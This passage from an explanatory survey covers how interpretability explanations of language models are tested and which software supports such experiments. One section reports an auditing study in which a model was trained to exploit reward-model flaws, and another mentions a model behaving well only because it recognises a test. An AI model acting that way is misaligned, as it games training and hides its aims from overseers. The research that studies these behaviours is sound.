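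Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write instead of what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its output is consistent even though its inputs mix computer security with religion. Using the Jacobian lens, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This doesn't rule out neurons that contribute unrelated concepts on different prompts.

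None of these results shows that neurons are better units than learned features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoder features with neurons whose weak activations they had set to zero, and the features did better on every measure. The newer studies suggest that the difference may be smaller than researchers assumed, and researchers who use neurons don't have to train a second model or account for its errors. But an explanation can be long even when its neurons are readable. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

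## Tests of whether an explanation is right

An intervention can have the effect a researcher predicted even if the explanation behind the prediction is wrong. Patching along a dormant connection, as described earlier, can change the output as expected even though the model never used that connection. More often, several explanations predict the same result, so the experiment can't establish which is right. For example, the result of the Eiffel Tower patch is consistent with the patched state containing only the city, or the city along with other information.

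*Causal Abstraction* (2023) warns against "just-so" stories, which sound right but have no connection to the model's internal workings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of their definition of the field. A falsifiable explanation rules out some results, which researchers can then look for.

### Predictions on new prompts

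The mildest test is to apply an explanation to prompts that weren't used to form it. For example, a published analysis of Pythia-160M describes one attention head as a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026) checked this on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The description might still be right for the sentences in the original study, but then it should be limited to those sentences.

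New prompts that reuse the old sentence templates with different names mainly show that the first result wasn't a fluke. Prompts on which two explanations predict different answers are much more useful. But a wrong account of the internals may still predict the output correctly, so researchers also test circuits directly.

### Comparison with random circuits

The indirect object circuit reproduces 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, but that number is hard to judge without knowing how well an arbitrary part of the model would do. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared published circuits with random ones, using 100 random circuits in each comparison. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from the embeddings to the logits until it reached a chosen number of edges. A published circuit passed if they could conclude,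 at the 5% significance level, that it was more faithful than at least 90% of such random circuits, which required it to beat at least 96 of the 100.

The indirect object circuit and the later-year circuit, both from GPT-2 small, passed even when the random circuits were 90% of the size of the whole model. Two circuits from much smaller models, for induction and Python docstrings, passed against random circuits 30% of the size of the whole model. These results are good evidence that none of the four circuits is an arbitrary selection of edges, but they don't show that any of them is complete or free of unnecessary parts.

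Shi and colleagues also removed each circuit and measured the damage. In all four cases, this did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the model. But in the two GPT-2 circuits, it also did more damage than removing every edge in the model. This happened only when they replaced activations with values from altered prompts, not when they used zero ablation. They concluded that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

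### Stricter statistical tests

Shi and colleagues then tested whether the circuits had the properties of an ideal circuit. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. If $s_C$ and $s_M$ are their scores, the requirement is

$$\left|P(s_C > s_M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

To pass the test, the circuit should score higher than the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. A circuit that always scores even slightly lower than the model fails. But one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes, so the test works best alongside a measure of error size.

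In the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the full model's. If they are, some information about the task must lie outside the circuit. In the minimality test, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and compare each of its original edges with edges from those paths. An original edge fails if removing it has no more effect than removing an added one.

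| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python docstrings | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits pass every test, which suggests that the tests are not impossibly strict. The minimality failures can also be used to shrink circuits. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the later-year circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

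Passing either of the first two tests is weaker evidence than failing it. A circuit passes unless the data show a discrepancy, so a bad circuit could pass because the test used too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

### Faithfulness scores depend on the method

All these tests require the researcher to decide how to remove part of a model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. The studies differed in how finely they divided the model, whether they replaced whole outputs or single edges, which values they inserted, and at which token positions. They also differed in whether they damaged a clean run or repaired a corrupted one, and whether they intervened on the circuit or on the rest of the model.

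Miller and colleagues varied some of these choices for the indirect object circuit. Replacing edges instead of whole outputs gave much higher scores, while using activations from single prompts instead of averages gave lower ones. Replacing activations at every token position, instead of following the positions in the original explanation, also lowered scores. The original explanation is about particular edges at particular positions, so an edge-level test at those positions represents it best. In that test the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the full model's did.

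The order of the arithmetic affects how well a circuit appears to match the model. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging across the prompts before comparing gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit appears to match the model exactly. Comparing them on each prompt before averaging the absolute errors gives an average error of 1.

| Calculation | Faithfulness |
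|---|---|
| Average the logit differences, then divide: (3 + 2) / (4 + 1) | 100% |
| Divide for each prompt, then average: (75% + 200%) / 2 | 137.5% |

The original study averaged across prompts before computing the score. The second method, which scores each prompt before averaging, gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. It also showed how much scores varied between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A score becomes that large when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model much better on average than on many single prompts.

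These choices can also change which circuit counts as correct. One of the compiled transformers mentioned earlier calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its attention heads uses each token's position, which it receives through an edge from the input. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing. Replacing it with zero deletes the positions and breaks the calculation. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

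This explains why ACDC seemed to do so badly on the compiled models when it used activations from other inputs, a method called resample ablation. Its developers had compared its circuits with the ones that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues used the circuits that resample ablation requires, ACDC and both rival methods recovered them perfectly. They recommend choosing the ablation to fit the question. For example, mean ablation suits a researcher who only wants to know how the model chooses between two names, while zero ablation also includes the mechanism that decides a name should come next.

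### Swapping the values of a variable

Faithfulness tests check which parts of a model matter, but not whether a researcher has correctly described what they compute. To test a description, researchers write it as an algorithm and check whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm does. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. State an algorithm with named intermediate variables.
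2. Map each variable to particular activations in the network.
3. Replace those activations with their values from a source run, and make the matching change in the algorithm.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

Suppose a model adds three numbers, $a + b + c$, and a researcher thinks that it first computes $S = a + b$, then adds $c$, and that one MLP's output carries $S$. The target prompt is 2 + 3 + 4, so the normal answer is 9. If the researcher swaps in the MLP's output from the source prompt 6 + 1 + 7, the algorithm would add $S = 7$ from the source to $c = 4$ from the target, giving 11. The table shows what the network would answer after the swap, depending on what the MLP's output carries. The last column uses a different source prompt, 1 + 4 + 8, because its first two numbers also add up to 5.

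| What the MLP's output really carries | Source 6 + 1 + 7 | Source 1 + 4 + 8 |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 11 | 9 |
| Only $a$ | 13 | 8 |
| $b + c$ | 10 | 14 |
| The final total | 14 | 13 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 9 | 9 |

The swap with 6 + 1 + 7 is an interchange intervention, and here it separates all five possibilities. Over $N$ swaps, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share in which the network's output $y_n$ matches the algorithm's output $\hat{y}_n$:

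$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[y_n = \hat{y}_n\right]$$

The swap with 1 + 4 + 8 uses the idea behind causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022. If the explanation is right, activations with the same value of $S$ are interchangeable, so the answer should stay at 9. This swap alone can't show whether the MLP carries $S$ or contributes nothing. Causal scrubbing therefore also replaces everything the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from unrelated prompts. If the MLP contributed nothing, the sum of $a$ and $b$ would have to reach the output by some other route, and replacing the activations along that route would spoil the answer. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains after all the replacements.

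A causal scrubbing test can accept a description that is too detailed. Suppose a researcher's explanation is that the MLP carries $a$ and $b$ separately. The researcher would then swap only between prompts that have the same $a$ and the same $b$, and the answer would stay at 9 even though the MLP carries just their sum. The full method also treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues consider the full method often intractable in practice and left it out of their experiments.

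### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the formal theory behind interchange interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Let $\tau$ translate the states of a network $L$ into the states of an algorithm $H$, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two must then satisfy

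$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result has to give the same state as intervening on the algorithm and running that.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm for four binary inputs. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then outputs 1 if the two results are the same. The network that implements it has thirteen units, including the inputs and output. Each intermediate result corresponds to two units in the first hidden layer, and its value is 1 when those units are equal. The four units in the second hidden layer have no counterpart in the algorithm. An abstraction can leave out such detail as long as its remaining variables respond correctly to interventions.

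More than one set of variables can describe the same system. In another of their examples, a system stores whether the first pair matches, $D_1$, and the final answer, $D_2$, and then copies $D_2$ to the output. A researcher can define a new variable, $B_2$, that is 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. In normal operation, $B_2$ always shows whether the second pair matches. For example, if the first pair matches and the second does not, then $D_1 = 1$, $D_2 = 0$ and $B_2 = 0$. The system therefore also fits a description in which it stores the result for each pair and compares them at the end. Both descriptions give the right result for every intervention, provided the researcher translates the interventions too. For instance, changing only the first pair's result in the new description means changing both $D_1$ and $D_2$ in the old one.

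### Several explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines how often this kind of ambiguity arises. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations and test each one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Researchers first looked for parts of a network that computed XOR correctly on their own, and found 85. For each of these circuits, they worked out which logic gates (such as AND or OR) its neurons could represent. This gave 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could carry the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy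 (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

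The counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network may contain two copies of a calculation. Most researchers would also worry less about two circuits that differ by one redundant neuron than about two different algorithms. But the XOR network matched two different algorithms perfectly, which is the more serious problem. The experiments used tiny networks on simple tasks, and language models may be less ambiguous because they must fit so many tasks into the same weights. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale but argue that someone would have to show this.

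Researchers can respond in several ways when different explanations of a model pass the same tests. If an explanation lets them predict and control the model, it may not matter that another would do so equally well. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. Researchers who want a single explanation could choose the simplest, but experiments have found cases where simplicity does not single one out, and it is hard to justify rejecting an algorithm because it needs one more neuron. A more promising option is to require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, as the full theory of causal abstraction does. Researchers can also combine several kinds of test, since fewer explanations will pass all of them.

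### When the mapping does the work

In the arithmetic example, the researcher mapped $S$ directly to one MLP's output. In a real model, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train a mapping to find it. Distributed alignment search, described earlier, looks for directions in the activations, so its mapping is linear. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear mapping, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when non-linear ones are allowed.

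"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves the task, provided the mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations can be complicated enough. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that every possible output can be produced by some activation in each layer, and that the network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's variables. The match is tested by swapping part of the network's activation on one input for the corresponding part from another input, then checking whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would give. A sufficiently complicated mapping can identify both inputs, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose an activation that makes the later layers give that answer. The swap then succeeds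 because of what the mapping has computed, whatever algorithm the network uses.

Similar arguments are much older than neural network interpretability. Early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states. As Geiger and colleagues recount, a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too permissive.

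A proof that such a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used Pythia models and indirect object sentences, with an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the order of the names. With a nonlinear mapping, the IIA reached 100% in models with random weights. After full training, it was lower but still high in the models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most powerful mapping reached nearly perfect IIA at every step.

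On a task similar to pair matching, intermediate results seemed easier to find in the early layers than in the last one when researchers used a linear mapping. That pattern disappeared with nonlinear mappings, which were nearly perfect in every layer. A conclusion about where the model stores these results would therefore have depended partly on the choice of mapping.

The best reply is to test whether the mappings generalize. When Sutter and colleagues tested their mappings on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, the IIA was low. The mappings had evidently learned the names rather than a general way to read the order. Ordinary held-out sentences had not revealed this because they reused the same names. Geiger and colleagues also argue that researchers should decide which mappings to allow by considering generalization and prediction.

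Another reply is to keep the mapping linear. During training, the accuracy of linear mappings followed the 410-million-parameter model's own performance much more closely, which suggests that linear mappings depended more on what the model had learned. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task. Language models also probably store some information nonlinearly, which a linear mapping would miss. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise see no principled way to decide how powerful a mapping should be. A simple precaution is to run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search also scores well there, the result is weak evidence about the trained model.

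### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing a method on a network they already understand. Tracr, the compiler that produced the two transformers in the statistical tests, turns a short program into transformer weights, so researchers can check whether a method recovers the program. But compiled weights differ considerably from trained ones, so success on a compiled model may not carry over to trained models. To address this, InterpBench, a 2024 collection, provides small transformers trained to match a known algorithm under interchange interventions. Their weights are more like those of an ordinary model.

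A larger test used a planted objective instead of a planted algorithm. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit invented flaws in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. They taught the language model about the flaws through made-up documents. One flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

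Three of the four teams found the objective that researchers had planted in the model. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. This suggests that access to more than the outputs helps, but it's unclear how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the documents that described the flaws. The teams also had to discover only what the model was trying to do, which may require much less than explaining how it does it. Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident, because researchers can plant only objectives they have thought of.

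### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Different studies have used different models, tasks and scores, so their results are hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, provides a common set of all three. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and science questions from a test called ARC. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B and include one InterpBench model whose correct circuit is known.

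MIB has two parts. The first part tests how well methods find the circuit for a task, and it scores circuits over a range of sizes rather than at one fixed size. It also separates two aims that researchers often combine. One is to find the components that help the model perform well, and the other is to find those that reproduce its behavior, including its mistakes. This distinction matters for components such as the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit. The second part tests how well methods find where a model stores a variable of a given algorithm, using interchange interventions to score them.

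Attribution patching and methods that learn which edges to keep did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables, while the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because its training uses the same kind of swap as the test, and sparse autoencoders learn their features without being told which variable to look for. Still, the result fits the disappointing comparisons with linear probes described earlier.

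A high MIB score has the same limits as the tests behind it. For the ordinary language models, it can show only that a method's circuit behaves like the model under one type of ablation.

### Usefulness or complete explanation

Because it is hard to show that an explanation is right, some researchers have proposed judging methods by whether they help with concrete tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for this standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. The team recommended that researchers choose a problem that matters for making AI safe, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try simple methods such as prompting and linear probes before complicated ones. The team had come to think that attempts to reverse engineer whole models were progressing too slowly, and that measures such as reconstruction error were a poor guide to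 which methods were worth pursuing.

This standard avoids much of the trouble with competing explanations. If a method detects harmful requests better than the alternatives on new data, it has succeeded at that task whether or not its description of the model is unique. The standard also makes failure easier to recognize, as in the team's own comparison between sparse autoencoders and probes. But measuring success requires known answers, and some of the most important problems don't have them. A deception detector that works on models trained to deceive in known ways might fail on a model that deceives in an unanticipated way.

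In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for seeking complete explanations. He argued that understanding the mechanism matters most when different hypotheses predict the same behavior. For example, a model might behave well because it has good aims or because it has noticed that it is being tested. An account of its computation could distinguish these cases even if behavioral tests did not. The argument depends on the account being complete enough, since a partial circuit could omit the part that recognizes the test.

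Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this goal on philosophical grounds. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. They also say that the field's success depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

Gao's main practical evidence comes from small transformers that OpenAI researchers trained so that nearly all the weights were zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, the researchers found circuits small enough to understand in detail. These models were built to be easier to interpret and were much less capable than ordinary ones that use similar amounts of computation, so the result shows that nearly complete explanations are possible for some transformers, but not yet for the models people use.

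## Libraries and workbenches for running experiments

Most of the experiments described so far depend on software that can read or change a model's activations while the model runs. Ordinary language model code takes in tokens, returns logits and discards nearly all the activations in between. To read or change an activation before it is discarded, researchers attach a hook, a short function that the program calls whenever it reaches a chosen part of the model.

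### How a hook works

Researchers write most language models in PyTorch, which builds a model from nested modules. Each layer is a module that contains smaller modules for attention and the MLP. During the forward pass, which turns a prompt into logits, each module receives a tensor (an array of numbers) and returns another. A pre-hook runs just before a module and receives its input, while a forward hook runs just after it and receives its output. If a hook changes the tensor, the rest of the model uses the new values.

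The patch that made a model place the Colosseum in Paris needs two hooks, one to read a state and one to replace it:

```
function read(output):
    saved = copy of output at the 5th token

function replace(output):
    output at the 5th token = saved
    return output

attach read to layer 20
run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"
remove read

attach replace to layer 20
logits = run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of"
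remove replace

print logits["Paris"] - logits["Rome"]
```

Mistakes in code like this often produce no error message. If the researcher forgets the last "remove", the hook keeps patching every later run. If another model's tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into three tokens, the fifth token is no longer the end of the name, but the patch still runs and produces a result. Many libraries also count from zero, so their layer 20 is the twenty-first.

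An ordinary hook can access only values that pass into or out of a module. The weights that an attention head gives to earlier tokens exist inside the attention module, and the fastest implementations never store them in full. Researchers who need them have to use a slower implementation or a library that exposes them.

### TransformerLens, pyvene and NNsight

Handwritten hooks are also hard to reuse because model families name their parts differently. In Hugging Face's library, where most researchers get their models, GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h` and Llama's are under `model.layers`. *nnterp* (2025) presents a tool that gives such parts the same names across models. The paper also contrasts three other libraries that make hooks easier to use.

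TransformerLens is the library most closely tied to mechanistic interpretability. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), Neel Nanda developed it because standard software is optimized for training models, not for analyzing trained ones. Every useful activation has a fixed name, such as `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` for the residual stream after layer 5. In the examples in TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, one command runs a prompt and saves the named activations, and another runs it with the user's own functions attached.

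The developers originally rewrote each supported model to add these access points. This was slow, and version 2.0 covered only about two dozen model families. TransformerLens 3.0 keeps Hugging Face's own code and attaches the standard names through an adapter for each architecture. The developers say it can now load more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families. Older comparisons that call narrow coverage its main weakness are therefore partly out of date, although a new architecture still needs an adapter.

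In pyvene, the user describes an intervention as a set of options instead of writing a function. The options specify the layer, the component and the type of change, such as replacing a value or adding to it. Because this description is separate from the code that runs it, a researcher can save it to a file and share it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used pyvene to reproduce the main causal tracing result for GPT-2 XL in about 20 lines of code.

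The library can also combine states from several prompts. Wu and colleagues took the state at "language" from "The language of Spain is" and the state at "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is", and inserted both into "The capital of Spain is". The model's top five predictions then included "Italian". This example demonstrates the software, but one prompt is little evidence about how the model combines the two words.

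Some of pyvene's interventions are trainable, including distributed alignment search, the method that learns which direction to patch. In one test, Pythia-6.9B had to continue sentences such as "Sarah walked because" with "he" or "she". A linear probe predicted the gender with 100% accuracy at almost every layer and position, but swapping a learned direction changed the pronoun at far fewer. A researcher using only the probe could have concluded that nearly the whole network was involved in choosing the pronoun.

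NNsight works with any PyTorch network, including ones that are not language models. It differs from the other two mainly in that it can send an experiment to another computer. For experiments on one machine, the choice of library has little effect on speed. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) timed activation patching on 32 sentences in Llama-3.1-8B, and all the libraries took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds. TransformerLens, tested in an earlier version, took about 21 seconds to load the model, compared with 4.5 to 6 for the others, probably because it converted the weights to a standard format. It was also slower at patching GPT-2 XL, taking 0.21 seconds compared with about 0.07. The researchers recommend choosing by features and ease of use, which seems right because most of these differences are small.

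Speed matters more for large numbers of runs. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for software that serves models to many users, was 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on a single processor in its developers' tests. The developers also say that it is less flexible than NNsight or TransformerLens, and that a planned version of NNsight would close the speed gap.

### The intervention graph

With ordinary hooks, the researcher's code has to run on the machine that holds the model. NNsight avoids this by recording the experiment first and running it later. In one example, the user gives Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in layer 16 to 10, after which the model can continue with "lie" instead of "truth". The lines that set the neurons look like ordinary PyTorch code, but NNsight doesn't run them immediately. It adds them to an intervention graph and runs the graph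 after the block of code is complete.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define this graph as an addition to the model's own. Let $V$ be the tensors that the model computes and $A$ its operations, and let $V'$ and $A'$ be the tensors and operations in the user's edit. Two sets of connections join them:

$$\text{getters} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \text{setters} \subseteq V' \times A$$

A getter passes a tensor from the model to one of the user's operations, and a setter passes a result back to the model. For example, a user can halve an MLP's contribution with a getter that takes the MLP's output, an operation that multiplies it by 0.5, and a setter that sends the result to the addition that updates the residual stream.

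The combined graph must not contain a loop. A user can take a state from layer 10 and insert it at layer 30, but not the reverse within the same run, because layer 30 can't be computed until layer 10 is finished. To move a state from a later layer to an earlier one, the user saves it in one run and inserts it in a second.

### Running the graph on remote models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the U.S. National Science Foundation, runs these graphs on models that it keeps loaded. The user adds the option `remote=True`, and the experiment goes through five steps:

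1. NNsight turns the graph into a text file and sends it to NDIF.
2. NDIF passes it to the machines that hold the requested model.
3. For a very large model such as Llama-3.1-405B, each group of processors holds one slice of the weights and receives a copy of the whole graph.
4. The processors run the model and the user's operations together.
5. NDIF collects the values that the user asked to save and sends only those back.

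Calculating the logit difference on NDIF's server saves a lot of time because only one number has to be sent to the user. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-405B has 16,384 numbers at each layer and token, so saving all 126 layers for a 1,000-token prompt would produce about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Petals, an older system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, has to send the hidden states to the user's machine for editing and then back again. In a comparison by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the two systems were about equally fast for ordinary predictions, but NDIF was much faster for patching.

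NDIF keeps its models loaded, so users also don't have to wait for them to load. On the researchers' own cluster, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. Sending a request to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

Sending a graph is also safer than sending a program. Anthropic's internal system for remote experiments, Garçon, lets researchers run any code inside the model, so two people could interfere with each other's work and each needs a separate copy. NDIF limits users to the operations that a graph can contain and applies their changes without altering the shared weights, so many people can use the same copy.

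Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service partly because interpretability research focused on weak models. They looked at 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied only models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. They blame engineering barriers and, in earlier years, a shortage of capable open models. Some researchers also choose small models because their circuits are easier to trace, a reason that faster servers won't remove. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service with the same purpose and calls the need to host models locally a significant barrier.

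### Murano's five phases and its checks

An experiment usually needs several operations in a row, and each library may store its results differently. Murano, the software that Bayat Makou and colleagues used to repeat the indirect object study, connects these operations into one pipeline. It builds on NNsight and nnterp and groups its steps into five phases. A typical patching study could use them like this:

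| Phase | What happens in a patching study |
|---|---|
| Load | Read in the model and the pairs of source and target prompts |
| Record | Save the outputs of the attention heads |
| Attribute | Estimate which heads contribute most to the answer |
| Intervene | Replace those heads' outputs with the ones from the source run |
| Evaluate | Calculate how far the logit difference moved |

Users can skip or repeat phases. The steps share one container of named results and use the same addresses for parts of the model. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. Shared addresses remove a common source of errors, in which the same name refers to different components in different libraries.

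Murano also checks whether the steps in a pipeline fit together. Each step declares which results it needs and which it produces. Before each step, the `run()` command checks that the required results exist and have the declared type. The `validate()` command checks the whole sequence before anything runs, but it assumes the pipeline starts with no results. If the pipeline continues from an earlier experiment, a problem in a late step may appear only after the earlier steps have finished.

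These checks miss some mistakes in the software itself. `run()` does not check that a step's output matches its declared type. If two steps store results under the same name, Murano warns the user, but the later result replaces the earlier one. When saving, Murano skips any type of result it cannot store, usually with a warning.

The checks do not show whether an experiment makes sense. In one demonstration, Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for a sparse autoencoder feature for California in Gemma 2 2B and added its direction to the activations while the model generated text. At a strength of 420, two of the four continuations contained broken or repeated fragments of words. At 2,000, all four collapsed into repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento". Murano ran every step as instructed but could not detect that the strength was too high, and it could not have detected unsuitable prompts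 or a position that pointed to the wrong word.

Pipelines shorten the code. The sweep over attention heads took 17 statements in Murano and 35 when written directly in NNsight. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that these counts don't measure how easy the software is to use. Shorter code can also hide a choice that affects the result. For example, Murano's path patching recomputes MLP outputs unless the user freezes them.

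### Interfaces for editing text and neurons

All of these libraries require some programming, but researchers have also built interfaces that let users explore a model by clicking. GLTR, described earlier, only displayed probabilities for a finished text. A year later, *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) introduced Google's tool of the same name, which let users edit the text and see how the results changed.

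One demonstration used a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. A search for "not" returned 56 reviews, all of which the classifier had labeled correctly. The researchers then examined one that it had labeled negative, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie". In the display, "not" and "ultimate" appeared to matter most. Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and changing "ultimate" to "worst" instead made it mildly positive.

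The tool can also calculate accuracy for any group of examples. Tenney and colleagues tested whether a model could identify which person a pronoun refers to, and selected the sentences about jobs held mostly by men. When the pronoun referred to the person with the job, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% for female ones. Looking at one sentence would not have revealed this pattern. The interface shows attention patterns but offers little support for changing a model's internal states, because the developers wanted it to work with many kinds of software.

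*LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) lets users inspect and change MLP neurons. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding gives the tokens the neuron promotes. For each layer, the interface shows the top predictions before and after the MLP and the ten neurons that responded most strongly. Users can set a neuron's activity to zero or raise it to the level of the most active neuron in that layer. They can also search the whole model for neurons that promote certain words.

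For the prompt "My wife is working as a", GPT-2's top predictions were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". Geva and colleagues searched for words about software and found two neurons that promote them. When they turned both on, the top predictions became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". Because they had chosen the neurons for this effect, the result doesn't show what caused the original bias.

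### Interfaces for tracing a prediction

OpenAI released the Transformer Debugger in March 2024 for research on small language models. The user picks a prompt and two possible next tokens, and the software identifies neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features that favor one token over the other. It also shows automatically written descriptions of these components. The user can switch some of them off and see whether the relative probability of the two tokens changes, which makes it possible to find a potential explanation and test it on that prompt in the same interface.

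Meta's *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) draws the paths through a model that contribute most to a prediction. It traces the prediction backward and keeps only the connections above a chosen threshold. Clicking on a connection shows which heads or neurons contributed to it and which tokens they promote or suppress. For a prompt about a war that began in 1732, the tool showed an MLP in layer 10 of a small model promoting numbers above 32.

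Tufanov and colleagues say that their method is about 100 times faster than typical patching, because it calculates contributions instead of running the model again for each component. This makes it practical to explore models with up to 30 billion parameters. But the interface doesn't let users change an activation, so they would need other software to find out whether the prediction depends on the MLP in layer 10. Raising the threshold removes connections from the display but doesn't change the model.

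Neuronpedia began as a website for looking up features and now offers many of the methods described earlier. Users can see what activates a feature, steer a model with it and build attribution graphs. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced graphs that include attention. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* works on models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. Neuronpedia added Natural Language Autoencoders in May and released its own library, interp-engine, in August. That month, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the documentation of several tools and found that Neuronpedia's covered steering but not activation patching.

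NDIF opened a public beta of its Workbench on October 10, 2025. The Workbench runs on NNsight and NDIF's servers and lets people explore models with up to 405 billion parameters without writing code. In May 2026, *Edu logit lens* (skysneakers, 2026) proposed adding tutorial pages for the logit lens and activation patching.

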